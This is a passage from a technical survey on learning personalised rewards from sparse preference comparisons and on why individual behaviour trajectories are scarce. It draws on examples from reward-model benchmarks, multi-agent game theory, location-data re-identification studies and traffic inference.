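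When answers were reduced to yes or no, the trained model needed almost as many people as simple averaging. It needed about 44 per cent fewer with five-point answers and about 54 per cent fewer with 11-point answers. Averaging wastes information on longer scales because, to estimate the share of people who would answer 2 or lower, it counts the answers up to 2 and treats a 3 the same as a 5. Graded answers are therefore more useful than yes-or-no answers when a developer can reach only a few people, although this evidence comes from survey questions in one country.

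### Sharing most of the reward function

People who disagree about style may still agree that an answer should be correct. Most personalised reward models therefore learn a common base from everyone and only a few numbers for each person. In Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, the reward that person $u$ gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + w_{u,2}\,\phi_2(x,y) + \cdots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

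Everyone shares the base reward functions $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_K$, but each person $u$ has their own weights $w_u$. Suppose one base function rewards detail and the other friendliness. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for friendliness, while answer B scores 1 and 2. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 2.6 and B a reward of 1.2, and so prefers A. A person with the weights reversed gives A 1.4 and B 1.8, and so prefers B.

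Sharing base functions across people can greatly reduce the number of comparisons each person has to make. The language model behind these reward models represents each answer with 4,096 numbers, so a separate reward function for each person would need 4,096 personal weights. Cai and colleagues use two base functions, so each person needs only two weights. Under the error bound for simple rewards, the required number of comparisons grows with the number of unknown weights, so each person would need to make about 2,000 times fewer comparisons. This assumes that the model has already learned good base functions from other people's comparisons.

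Researchers have found several ways to fill in the personal part:

- *FaST* (2025) fixes the base functions in advance, with one for each feature of an answer. Each user picks their favourite answers in a questionnaire, and the software learns only how much weight that user gives each feature.
- PAL assumes a limited number of user types and describes each person as a mixture of them.
- VPL uses a network to turn a person's earlier choices into a short list of numbers, which a shared reward model takes as an extra input.

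#### Learning from a handful of examples

The method of Cai and colleagues, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt. Training repeats three steps:

1. The software gives each person the same starting weights and adjusts them with one gradient step, using a tenth of that person's comparisons.
2. It tests the adjusted weights on the person's other comparisons.
3. It changes the starting weights and the base functions so that the adjusted weights would have done better, giving more importance to the people they served worst.

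For a new person, the software only has to adjust the weights to fit a few comparisons. When the researchers removed the training for this kind of adjustment, accuracy on people from the training set fell from 64.8 to 63.1 per cent. Removing the extra emphasis on badly served people lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses answers that nobody has labelled, but it first has to give the rewards for different prompts a common zero point. Suppose a model scores the two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and the two answers to another prompt 1 and 0, with the preferred answer higher each time. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet the rejected answer with 100 scores far above the preferred answer with 1. *PerSPL* pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

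Scores for different prompts are then easier to compare, and the software can use a person's labelled pairs to estimate how likely that person is to choose an answer with a given score. It labels the unlabelled answers for which its estimate has high confidence, ignores the rest, and retrains. The same answer can therefore count as good for one person and bad for another.

### What personalisation has gained

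PRISM, a 2024 dataset, contains conversations with language models by 1,500 people from 75 countries. It is the usual test for personalised reward models but has little data on each person. After removing people with fewer than six conversations, Cai and colleagues had 1,287 people with about six conversations each, and they used half of them for training. Their other test used OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. The 40 labellers had each judged thousands of pairs, but Cai and colleagues used only a limited number for training.

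The table compares a pooled Bradley-Terry model with a personalised one. "Known" people took part in the main training, while "new" people supplied only a few comparisons afterwards.

| Data and method | Labels per known person | Accuracy, pooled → personal | Labels per new person | Accuracy, pooled → personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, MRM | About 3 conversations | 64.3% → 64.8% | About 3 conversations | 64.2% → 64.9% |
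| Reddit summaries, MRM | 100 comparisons | 67.8% → 68.7% | 50 comparisons | 67.8% → 69.0% |
| Reddit summaries, MRM | 150 comparisons | 68.1% → 69.0% | 50 comparisons | 68.2% → 69.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, PerSPL | 25 comparisons | 80.3% → 83.0% | 12 comparisons | 78.1% → 81.0% |

The gains on PRISM are small. For known and new people combined, accuracy rose from 64.4 to 64.9 per cent, or one more correct prediction in every 200. A version of MRM built on a newer language model reached 65.3 per cent, but the newer model may explain some of that improvement. Most of the other personalised methods that Cai and colleagues tested did no better than the pooled model. PAL did worse, as did LoRe, another method with shared base functions.

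Most of PerSPL's larger gain over the pooled model on Chatbot Arena seems to come from the unlabelled answers and the adjusted scores, rather than from personal weights. LoRe, which has the same kind of reward model but learns only from labelled pairs, scored 81.3 per cent for known people and 78.4 per cent for new ones.

The size of the gain also depends on the quality of the pooled model. On the Reddit summaries with 100 labels per known person, Xu and colleagues report a gain of 7.5 points over their pooled model, from 63.2 to 70.7 per cent. The pooled model that Cai and colleagues trained for the same setting scored 67.8 per cent, so a weak baseline may explain much of the gain.

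Average accuracy can also hide people whose choices the reward model predicts badly. On PRISM, MRM correctly predicted the choices of the lowest-scoring tenth of people only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of this is due to chance. If the true accuracy were 65 per cent for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43 per cent.

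### Why short histories can mislead

A few choices are weak evidence of a person's taste. Suppose someone prefers short answers to long ones 60 per cent of the time. If they compare five such pairs, there is a 32 per cent chance that they pick the long answer in most of them. In that case, a reward model that relies on those five choices will learn the opposite of what the person wants, while a pooled model would have been little affected by them.

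Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether personal weights improve accuracy. They split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, so setting the deviations to zero leaves a pooled model. They trained on data from 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within chance. The result was the same when they limited the test to the people with the most comparisons, and personal weights did not reliably improve accuracy on PRISM either.

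Using five comparisons to learn each person's deviations lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for 60 new people. With more comparisons, learning deviations neither lowered nor improved accuracy.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial people with conflicting tastes. A single reward function predicted their choices with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for personal reward functions. When the researchers planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. They caution that real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form that their reward model cannot represent. Similar answers probably don't explain the result on Community Alignment, since that dataset was designed to offer people a real choice.

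They also found a serious error in LoRe's public code. It stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the general reward model LoRe started from.

Longer histories do not always solve the problem. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of the 20 people with the longest histories in a dataset of product reviews. On average, these models tracked quality slightly better than a pooled model. But for a quarter of the people, the personal model gave nearly every review the same score, and the personal models as a group chose worse reviews than the pooled model did. Also training each model to estimate its own uncertainty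 made the models more reliable. Zhang and He measured quality by how closely the wording of a generated review matched the person's own review, so they did not test human comparisons directly.

Other evidence is more favourable. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked answers for new users with short histories better than a 235-billion-parameter general model, although language models supplied the correct rankings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on questions where the best answer depends on the user. A general reward model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 66 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, while its 20-billion-parameter version did so only 63 to 67 per cent of the time. Using a larger general model is therefore not a reliable way to predict what an individual wants.

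A person's preferences may be easier to learn from their own writing than from comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) matched VPL using a profile of each user's content and no preference labels, while VPL had labelled comparisons from the same users. This test also measured overlap with a reference text. The case for personalised rewards is therefore strongest where tastes clearly conflict, and weak for ordinary chatbot comparisons with only a few labels per person.

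### Agents with different values

A common base with personal weights also works for agents that take many steps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each value, such as comfort, its own reward function, which all agents share. An agent's value system is the set of weights it gives to those rewards. One driver might weight comfort at 0.7 and fuel at 0.3, and another driver the reverse. The researchers learn both the reward functions and each agent's weights from demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories.

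Learning the weights is difficult when the values are correlated. If the most comfortable route is usually also the most economical, a driver who takes it reveals little about which value matters more. Trajectories are informative when the values conflict, but an individual driver may rarely face such a choice. This problem complicated the simulation of routes in Shanghai. For very large populations, researchers may instead model an average agent or a few archetypes.

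Each driver in this approach solves a separate problem. But when agents affect one another, knowing their rewards is not enough to choose a good policy, because the best action for one depends on what the others do.

### Why recordings of good joint behaviour are not enough

In game theory, a standard target for agents with different rewards is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy (one policy for each agent) from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap, which is zero at an equilibrium, measures how far a joint policy falls short by adding up what each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

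For a single agent, a pessimistic learner can succeed with data that cover only good behaviour. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proved that data covering only the equilibrium are not enough in two-player zero-sum games. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to data that contain comparisons instead of rewards.

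#### A counterexample with two players

The proof uses two small games. The row player chooses Top or Bottom and wants a high payoff, while the column player chooses Left or Right and wants a low one.

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, the row player does better with Top and the column player does better with Left, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is Top-Left. In game 2, all the incentives are reversed, so the equilibrium is Bottom-Right.

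Now suppose the dataset contains only Top-Left and Bottom-Right. It covers the equilibrium of each game, but each player's reward is 0.5 for both outcomes in both games. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each player therefore prefers either outcome with probability 0.5, whichever game is being played, so no algorithm can tell the games apart, even with unlimited comparisons of these two outcomes.

Any policy that an algorithm chooses must therefore do badly in at least one of them. Let $p$ be the probability that the row player chooses Top, and $q$ the probability that the column player chooses Left. In game 1, the row player could gain $0.5(1-p)$ by always choosing Top, and the column player could gain $0.5(1-q)$ by always choosing Left. Adding these gains, and doing the same for game 2, gives

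$$\text{gap}_1 = 1 - \frac{p+q}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{gap}_2 = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The two gaps always add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. Choosing Top-Left gives a gap of 0 in game 1 and 1 in game 2, and tossing a coin for every action gives 0.5 in both.

The data do not show what happens when one player deviates alone. If they also contained Bottom-Left, the row player could compare it with Top-Left. The row player would prefer Top-Left 62 per cent of the time in game 1 and 38 per cent in game 2, so enough comparisons would show which game the players were in. Traffic recordings can have the same gap. If every driver always waits their turn, the recordings do not show what a driver would gain by pushing in.

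#### Covering each agent's deviations

Data have unilateral coverage if they cover the equilibrium and every joint policy in which exactly one agent departs from it. Zhang and colleagues prove that such data are enough to find an approximate equilibrium from comparisons, provided that rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on known features. For each joint policy, their algorithm overestimates what each agent could earn by deviating and underestimates what it earns now, then picks the policy with the smallest difference. A policy is therefore less likely to be picked if the data cover deviations from it poorly. The algorithm takes too long to run in practice, so they used a simpler one for their experiments.

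Unilateral coverage requires data on far fewer action combinations than full coverage. If five drivers each choose once among ten actions, there are $10^5 = 100{,}000$ possible combinations. When each driver has one fixed action in the equilibrium, the equilibrium and every deviation by a single driver make up only $1 + 5 \times 9 = 46$ of them.

The idea was tested in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents work together. Each dataset had 960 trajectories, and a program supplied the comparisons. In the unilateral trajectories, one expert worked with a less skilled partner.

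| Dataset | Two experts | One expert, one less skilled | Two less skilled | Random actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 100% | – | – | – | 3 |
| Experts and random | 75% | – | – | 25% | 35 |
| With unilateral data | 50% | 25% | – | 25% | 222 |
| All four kinds | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 239 |

The dataset with the most expert behaviour gave the worst result. When all the trajectories are about equally good, comparisons between them are nearly random, so the reward model learns little. Adding random behaviour helped somewhat, but replacing some of the expert trajectories with unilateral ones helped far more.

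Three other simulated tasks support the theory less clearly. In a communication task, adding random trajectories was enough, and adding unilateral ones didn't improve results further. In a task where agents had to spread out over several landmarks, the choice of dataset hardly mattered. In a game of tag, which requires precise movements, the share of expert behaviour mattered more than the variety of the data. Unilateral data therefore seem most useful when success depends on how agents respond to each other's strategies.

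#### When some of the data are false

In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study attacks that change a share $\varepsilon$ of the dataset, including both trajectories and preferences. Their algorithms first estimate each agent's reward with a method that tolerates some false data, then look for a joint policy with a small estimated Nash gap. With unilateral coverage, the attack adds a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the guaranteed bound on the gap. With uniform coverage, where the data represent every relevant kind of joint behaviour, the added term is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$.

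Reducing the false data from 4 per cent to 1 per cent would therefore halve this part of the guarantee with unilateral coverage and cut it to about a quarter with uniform coverage. The guarantee also worsens in proportion to the number of agents.

Both algorithms take too long to run, so Nika and colleagues also consider a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute. In this equilibrium, the agents follow a coordinated plan, and none of them can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. A much faster algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium of this kind from data with unilateral coverage, and the effect of false data still grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The stronger protection against false data requires uniform coverage, which for the five drivers could mean recording all 100,000 combinations instead of 46, unless many of them share the same features.

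## Why records of individual behaviour are hard to obtain

With five real drivers, even the smaller figure of 46 combinations requires recording what each driver did and what the others were doing at the time. A simulator stores this automatically, but on a real road somebody has to measure it, store it and have permission to share it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* that most methods for inferring rewards assume complete records of situations and actions, which existing datasets are unlikely to contain unless someone collected the data for this purpose.

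### What a usable record contains

A usable record follows one entity under a stable identity. At each step it gives the situation, the action and the other options, and it covers enough steps to show a pattern. This is one row from an invented record of a driver's trips:

| Driver | Situation | Action | Options | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4817 | Friday, 17:42, raining; 12 minutes from home by the main road, 15 by the side road | Took the side road | Main road, side road | 6 of 14 |

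The driver gave up three minutes to take the side road, so they probably valued something about it more than the time. If any one of the five fields were missing, this conclusion would be unsupported or much weaker.

| Missing | If people judge the trip | If an algorithm infers the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nobody can join the steps into one driver's trip | Drivers with opposite tastes blend into an average |
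| Situation | The judge cannot tell whether the detour was sensible | The cost of the choice is unknown |
| Action | There is nothing to judge | There is nothing to explain |
| Options | A forced detour looks like a bad decision | A forced detour looks like a preference |
| Enough steps | The judge cannot see where the detour led | One odd choice may be a mistake |

The options are the easiest field to overlook. If the driver's choice follows the same logistic curve as a comparison, the probability of taking the side road depends on how its reward compares with the main road's. If the police had closed the main road, that probability would be 1 for any reward function, so the row would contain no information about the driver's preferences. An algorithm that wrongly treated the main road as open would infer that the driver likes side roads.

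An algorithm that has to learn what a particular driver wants can learn it only from that driver's choices, so it needs a record of them. A human judge depends less on such records, because someone who already knows what good driving looks like can rate a merge without knowing who the driver is.

### Sensors record positions, not reasons

In Fortaleza, a Brazilian city of about 3 million people, 272 roadside sensors read the number plates of passing cars. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) uses four hours of these readings, from a Friday in September 2017, to infer what drivers care about. Two successive readings of the same car could be a few metres or several kilometres apart, and the sensors did not record what the car did in between.

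The researchers also had to guess where trips began and ended. They counted a new trip if more than 30 minutes passed between two readings, and treated the last sensor on each trip as the destination. A parent who stopped for ten minutes to collect a child would appear to have made one trip with a strange detour.

Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues used a reward function with two features, road distance and average travel time. A random error term stood for everything else the driver knew. They assume that drivers choose sensibly and look erratic only to an observer who lacks some of the drivers' information. The fitted weights suggest that time mattered far more than distance. The model predicted the next sensor correctly 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent for always guessing the sensor with the shortest travel time.

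Position data can therefore support a useful average reward function. However, the model gave all drivers the same weights, and simply counting how often cars went from one sensor to another predicted even better, at 74.1 per cent. These counts contain no reward function, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has found drivers' reasons.

People can move in the same way for opposite reasons. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) gives the example of New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, where mobility data "captured movement but not purpose". When people travelled less, they might have been isolating by choice, or hardship might have forced them to change their working hours. Choosing to isolate suggests that they valued safety over income, but a forced change in hours is little evidence of what they valued.

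Better measurement is possible but harder. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski point out that logging a computer user's clicks is much easier than tracking their eye movements or having them think aloud. Clicks show what the user chose, while the other methods give some idea of what the user considered.

Even a perfect record of actions may not reveal what someone wants. *Multiagent-based Participatory Urban Simulation through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suzuki, 2017) gives the example of people who smoke every day while intending to quit. An algorithm that assumes people do what they want will infer that they want to smoke. Researchers also have no true reward function to check the result against, whereas they had one for the Atari games.

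### Institutions keep totals

Public bodies often collect information about individuals but publish it as totals. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, simulated New York's 8.4 million residents during the pandemic using such statistics. The census data grouped ages and incomes into ranges to protect privacy. Infection figures were weekly and employment figures monthly, and the researchers fitted the model to data for whole boroughs.

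Monthly totals don't show which people changed their behaviour. Suppose 60 of 100 people work in March, and 60 work in April after a stimulus payment. The same 60 may have worked in both months, so nobody responded to the payment. Or 40 of them may have stopped working while the 40 who had not been working started, so 80 people changed what they did. Both histories give the same totals but imply very different reward functions. For the same reason, Chopra and colleagues could compare their simulated residents only with group figures, and they describe checking individual behaviour as an unsolved problem.

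Kangasrääsiö and Kaski note that full trajectories take more storage than summaries, so an organisation tends to keep only what it expects to need. A health department counting infections, for example, does not need a record of what each infected person did each day. *Human Behavior Simulation*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), attributes the scarcity of individual data mainly to privacy and security.

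### Four points can single out a person

A location record can identify someone even after its publisher has removed the name. Suppose somebody knows four places and times at which a New Yorker was present, and each place was so crowded that one resident in a hundred was there. If the four were independent, the expected number of residents who matched all of them by chance would be

$$8{,}400{,}000 \times 0.01^4 = 0.08$$

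A trace that matches all four points would then almost certainly belong to that person. Real locations are not independent, because neighbours and colleagues share many of them, but the measured figures are still high.

In the best-known measurement, by de Montjoye and colleagues, four location points were enough to tell the vast majority of people apart, according to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* puts the figure at 95 per cent. A later study, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used locations accurate only to about a square kilometre and an hour. Four points still singled out up to 93 per cent of people, according to *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026).

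The share varies between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that it was nearly 75 per cent in the Chinese city of Shenzhen and levelled off near 80 per cent with more points. One possible reason is that many people there made few calls, which left fewer points to match.

After singling out a trace, someone must still link it to outside information, such as a home address, to name its owner. People have done this repeatedly. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how outsiders recovered the identities of New York taxis from published trip records. Anyone with photographs of celebrities beside numbered cabs could then track the celebrities' journeys.

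#### What the law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, data counts as anonymous only if nobody could be expected to identify the person with the technology available at the time, allowing for future developments. EU guidance sets three tests, which are whether anyone could single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them. Detailed location records fail the first test.

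The country-scale study also compares its results with the looser standard of the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data, which accepts a re-identification risk of 5 per cent. The study's lowest estimate was 22 per cent. Under these rules, a phone company cannot make its customers' trajectories anonymous just by deleting their names.

#### Why anonymising the data is not a simple solution

YJMob100K, a public dataset, contains the movements of 100,000 phone users in Japan over 75 days. Its publishers replaced the coordinates with an unlabelled grid and the dates with day numbers. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) recovered both. It compared the density of the traces with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying every quarter-turn and mirror image, and Nagoya matched best. On five weekdays, people in the data behaved as if they were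 on holiday. These days fitted the Japanese calendar only if the record began on 15 September 2019.

Mishra and colleagues then tested stronger protection, including random noise added to each location. Much of the identifying structure remained at settings that kept the data useful. Strong protection badly distorted where people appeared to live and travel. In reward learning, such noise can put a driver on the wrong road and so change which route the driver appears to have chosen.

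Publishers can also remove the user identifiers and release each trip separately. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) tested how well an attacker who knew four random points from a person's trips could find the rest of the trips. On a scale from 0 to 1, where missed trips and trips that belonged to someone else both lowered the score, the median was 0.72 in one dataset and 0.28 in another. For the most exposed quarter of people in the first dataset, the attack found about 18 of 21 trips on average. Removing identifiers therefore removes the stable identity that reward learning needs, and it does not reliably protect people from a determined attacker.

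Linking traces to people is also becoming easier. It used to require considerable technical skill, but *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* cites evidence that AI agents can now do similar work on their own and at scale. This gives data holders more reason to refuse researchers' requests.

People can also refuse to take part. Contact-tracing apps could have recorded individual encounters during the pandemic, but some leaked sensitive data, which reduced adoption and led to stricter rules. Chopra reports that the apps reached only 21 per cent of the US population at their peak. If cautious people were less likely to install them, the records would also have misrepresented the population's behaviour.

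### Companies hold many of the best records

Sometimes a detailed record exists but belongs to somebody else. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski mention measuring devices that a researcher may be unable to change because a third party owns them. The New York simulation was similarly limited because its information about trips to work and leisure came from Google's mobility trends, which summarise the location data that the company collects from phones.

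Outsiders can sometimes obtain privately owned data. Companies buy and sell location data, and journalists have linked some of it to individuals even though it contained no names. The obstacles to obtaining location records may therefore be price and legal risk rather than secrecy. However, these records do not include a person's reasons for each movement or the other options they had.

Logs of people using AI agents could be far more complete than other records of individual behaviour. When an agent books a trip or edits a program, its software can record the user's request, the information available, every action and any corrections, usually under one account. If the agent offers several plans, the log can also include those. But the log may contain private messages, medical details or a customer's trade secrets, so the company that runs the agent has strong legal and commercial reasons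 not to share it.

Public collections such as PRISM contain conversations that people held for research, not records of an agent doing someone's work for months. It is unclear how much agent data companies would share under confidentiality agreements. The argument that they would withhold it rests more on their incentives than on documented refusals, so it is weaker than the evidence on privacy.

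### Rare situations and changing people

A large dataset may contain very few examples of the situation that matters. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues had data on 48,920 trips, but an event that affects one trip in 10,000 would appear in about five of them. A driver who makes two trips a day would encounter such an event about once every 14 years on average.

Recording more people helps with independent events, such as a tyre bursting, but much less with events that affect everyone at once. The Nagoya data cover 100,000 people but include only one major typhoon, Hagibis, which struck on 12 October 2019. The traces can show the responses of many different people to that storm, but not how the same people would respond to a weaker one, or to a second storm a week later.

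Zhang and colleagues describe behaviour in disasters and sudden accidents as an open problem because there is too little data from real emergencies to train a neural network. Records of ordinary behaviour are a poor guide, since panic and anxiety make people act differently from normal.

Researchers can stage an emergency instead. Suzuki describes an evacuation exercise at Kyoto Station that combined ten real people, tracked by GPS, with 3,000 simulated ones. The exercise showed that evacuees could follow a map on their phones more easily than a small three-dimensional view. But Suzuki warns that people in a simulation may behave very differently because they have no fear of death. A staged evacuation can therefore test instructions, but it is weaker evidence of the risks people would take in a real one.

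Collecting data for longer captures more rare events, but people may change in the meantime. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* followed 3.5 million people in 33 countries for a year. They kept trying new apps and dropping old ones at a roughly constant rate, while the number of apps they used stayed about the same. An old record would therefore become a worse guide to what they did next, although their preferences may not have changed, since new apps may have given them better options.

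In New York, people followed health measures less as the pandemic went on, which Chopra attributes partly to fatigue and shrinking savings. Suppose a person stays at home on 80 per cent of occasions in spring and 40 per cent in autumn. Under the logistic model, the reward for staying at home is 1.39 higher than the reward for going out in spring and 0.41 lower in autumn. If the record contains equally many occasions from each season, the combined rate is 60 per cent, and the learned reward for staying at home is 0.41 higher even though the person now prefers to go out.

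A person's choices might change because their savings have changed, even if their reward function has not. If the record leaves out savings, this looks the same as a change in taste. Short records contain too few choices to infer a reward function, while long ones need a fuller description of the person's situation.

### Where individual trajectories are plentiful

These obstacles did not prevent one team from filming 26 groups of ten guppies in a tank. The team filmed from above and published the fish's positions at ten frames a second, in records lasting 2 to 28.5 seconds. Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, later used these tracks to infer what the fish valued. They found that swimming in the same direction as the group mattered more to the fish than heading for a shaded shelter.

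Schafer and colleagues used recordings of fish in a small tank, where the camera could see nearly everything relevant and privacy was not a concern. They still assumed that all the fish had the same preferences. They described each moment by two angles, which gave 1,296 possible situations and about 1.7 million possible changes between them. The recordings contained only 7,816 different changes, less than 0.5 per cent of the total, so the researchers used smooth functions to fill the gaps. Wild animals would be harder to model, because they face more varied conditions and a camera cannot follow them everywhere.

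Driving data are plentiful for similar reasons when the task is small, such as merging. The NGSIM freeway recordings capture most of what matters in a merge. The driver can speed up, slow down or change lanes, so the options are fairly clear. But a car crosses the recorded stretch quickly, and the data do not show how the same driver behaves on other roads or other days.

Video games come closest to providing a complete record of individual behaviour, because the software creates the situation, receives every action and enforces the rules that determine the options. The human demonstrations in the Minecraft dataset are an example. Opponents in competitive games such as poker and StarCraft hide information from one another, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski note, but the operator of an online game can record both sides. The main obstacle for an outside researcher is then getting access to the operator's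 data.

### Which domains face a real shortage

Whether trajectories are scarce depends on the decision someone wants to model as well as on the number of recordings.

| Domain | What is plentiful | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in a tank | Positions and movements | Long records of one individual |
| Cars merging or following each other | Speeds, gaps and manoeuvres | The same driver on other days |
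| Video games | Situations, actions and options | Outside access to operators' records |
| Travel through a city | Locations over weeks or months | Purposes, options and safe ways to publish |
| Health and work decisions in an epidemic | Totals for groups | Individual histories and reasons |
| Work with AI agents | Detailed logs inside companies | Outside access |

Individual trajectories are therefore not scarce for short physical movements and many games. For city travel, researchers can obtain many traces but not the reasons behind them. Trajectories are most clearly scarce for decisions about health, work and money, which depend on private circumstances and unfold over months. They are also scarce for emergencies in almost every domain, even where ordinary behaviour is easy to record.

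## Learning rewards from aggregate or incomplete records

Published totals cannot show how individuals behave, however many days they cover. Suppose that half of a city's residents stay at home each day. The same half might stay at home every day, or all the residents might take turns, each staying at home half of the time. The daily totals would be the same in both cases.

Under the logistic curve used for comparisons, residents of the mixed city value staying home and going out equally. In the split city, half the residents strongly prefer to stay home and the rest strongly prefer to go out. As with pooled comparisons, a reward function fitted to the total gives both options the same reward, which is wrong for everyone in the split city.

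If the residents of the mixed city choose independently instead of taking turns, the total in a city of a million would typically be about 500 above or below half a million, while the split city's total would never change. Weather and holidays move real totals by much more, so this difference is hard to detect.

### What extra data would show

Following the same people for two days is enough to tell the cities apart. Let $p$ be one resident's probability of staying at home. The daily total gives only the average of $p$. If each day's choice is independent, the share of residents at home on both days is the average of $p^2$:

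$$\text{average}(p^2) = (\text{average } p)^2 + \text{variance}(p)$$

In the mixed city, everyone has $p = 0.5$, so the variance is 0 and 25 per cent of residents are at home on both days. In the split city, $p$ is either 0 or 1, so the variance is 0.25 and 50 per cent are at home on both days. Surveying 100 residents about both days would almost always show which city they lived in. Longer records would help rule out habit, since some people may stay at home on Tuesday only because they did so on Monday.

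Economists faced this problem with women's employment. If 40 per cent of married women are in the labour force, the same 40 per cent may always work, or each woman may work for 40 per cent of her life. Goldin (1983), in *Life-Cycle Labor Force Participation of Married Women*, used work histories from a 1939 government survey to find out which was closer to the truth. Among married women born in the 1890s, 86 per cent of those in the labour force in 1939 had worked for at least half of the years since they first started work, compared with 19 per cent of those outside it. Real behaviour was therefore closer to the first case, in which the same women always work.

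Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) study commuters who choose a route each day and gradually update their estimates of the travel times. In *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, they prove that if all commuters learn at the same rate and are equally sensitive to delays, the daily count for each route is as informative about that rate and sensitivity as a complete record of every commuter.

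Daily counts hide much of the difference between commuters. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the true spread in learning rates was 0.5. The estimated spread was 0.48 from linked records and 0.22 from daily counts. Both gave the same average learning rate. Recording more commuters improved the estimated spread much more than recording the same commuters for longer.

Even the number of people behind a count may be unknown. In real data from Ann Arbor, Michigan, about three commuters a day travelled between the university hospital and a motorway junction. Wu and colleagues had to assume a group of ten commuters, which implies that each one did not make the trip on 70 per cent of days. With a group of 20, the figure would have been 85 per cent.

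Assumptions can sometimes make up for records that are not linked from one day to the next. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) proves that the shares of people choosing each option can reveal how common different types of people are, if the types behave differently enough. More data does not help if they are too alike.

Without such assumptions, a researcher can only calculate a range. If 90 per cent of people work in March and 90 per cent in April, then between 80 and 90 per cent work in both months. If 50 per cent work each month, the range is 0 to 50 per cent. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) calculates such ranges from every combination of individual records that fits the totals. Its results suggest that the ranges are rarely narrow enough to be useful without strong assumptions.

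### Rewards from a summary of each attempt

A summary of each person's trajectory is more informative than a total for the whole city. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski give the example of Alice, who chooses her route to work partly for the scenery. An observer knows how long each journey takes, but not which way she went. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning needs these summaries, the rule that turns a trajectory into a summary, and a simulator of the environment. It repeats four steps:

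1. The software picks a candidate reward function, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it.
2. The policy produces many complete trajectories in the simulator.
3. The software reduces each trajectory to the same kind of summary as the real data, such as its duration.
4. It measures how far the simulated summaries are from the observed ones, and uses all the results so far to choose the next candidate.

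The result is an estimate of how plausible each candidate is. For a candidate reward function $R$, the exact probability of a summary is a sum over every possible trajectory $\tau$:

$$P(\text{summary} \mid R) = \sum_{\tau} P(\text{summary} \mid \tau)\, P(\tau \mid R)$$

The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so the software usually estimates the sum over them from a sample. It can also skip the sum and measure how often a candidate reward function produces summaries close enough to the observed ones.

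In the first test, a simulated agent walked from the edge of a grid to its centre, across types of terrain with unknown penalties. The software received only the starting point and the number of steps. On small grids, the approximate versions recovered the penalties about as well as the exact calculation, and they also worked on grids too large for the exact one. In one typical case, the data determined the ratio between two penalties but not their overall size.

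How much a summary reveals depends on the environment. If Alice's route through the park takes 20 minutes and the main road takes 15, the duration shows which one she took. If both take 15 minutes, no number of recorded durations will show whether she likes the park.

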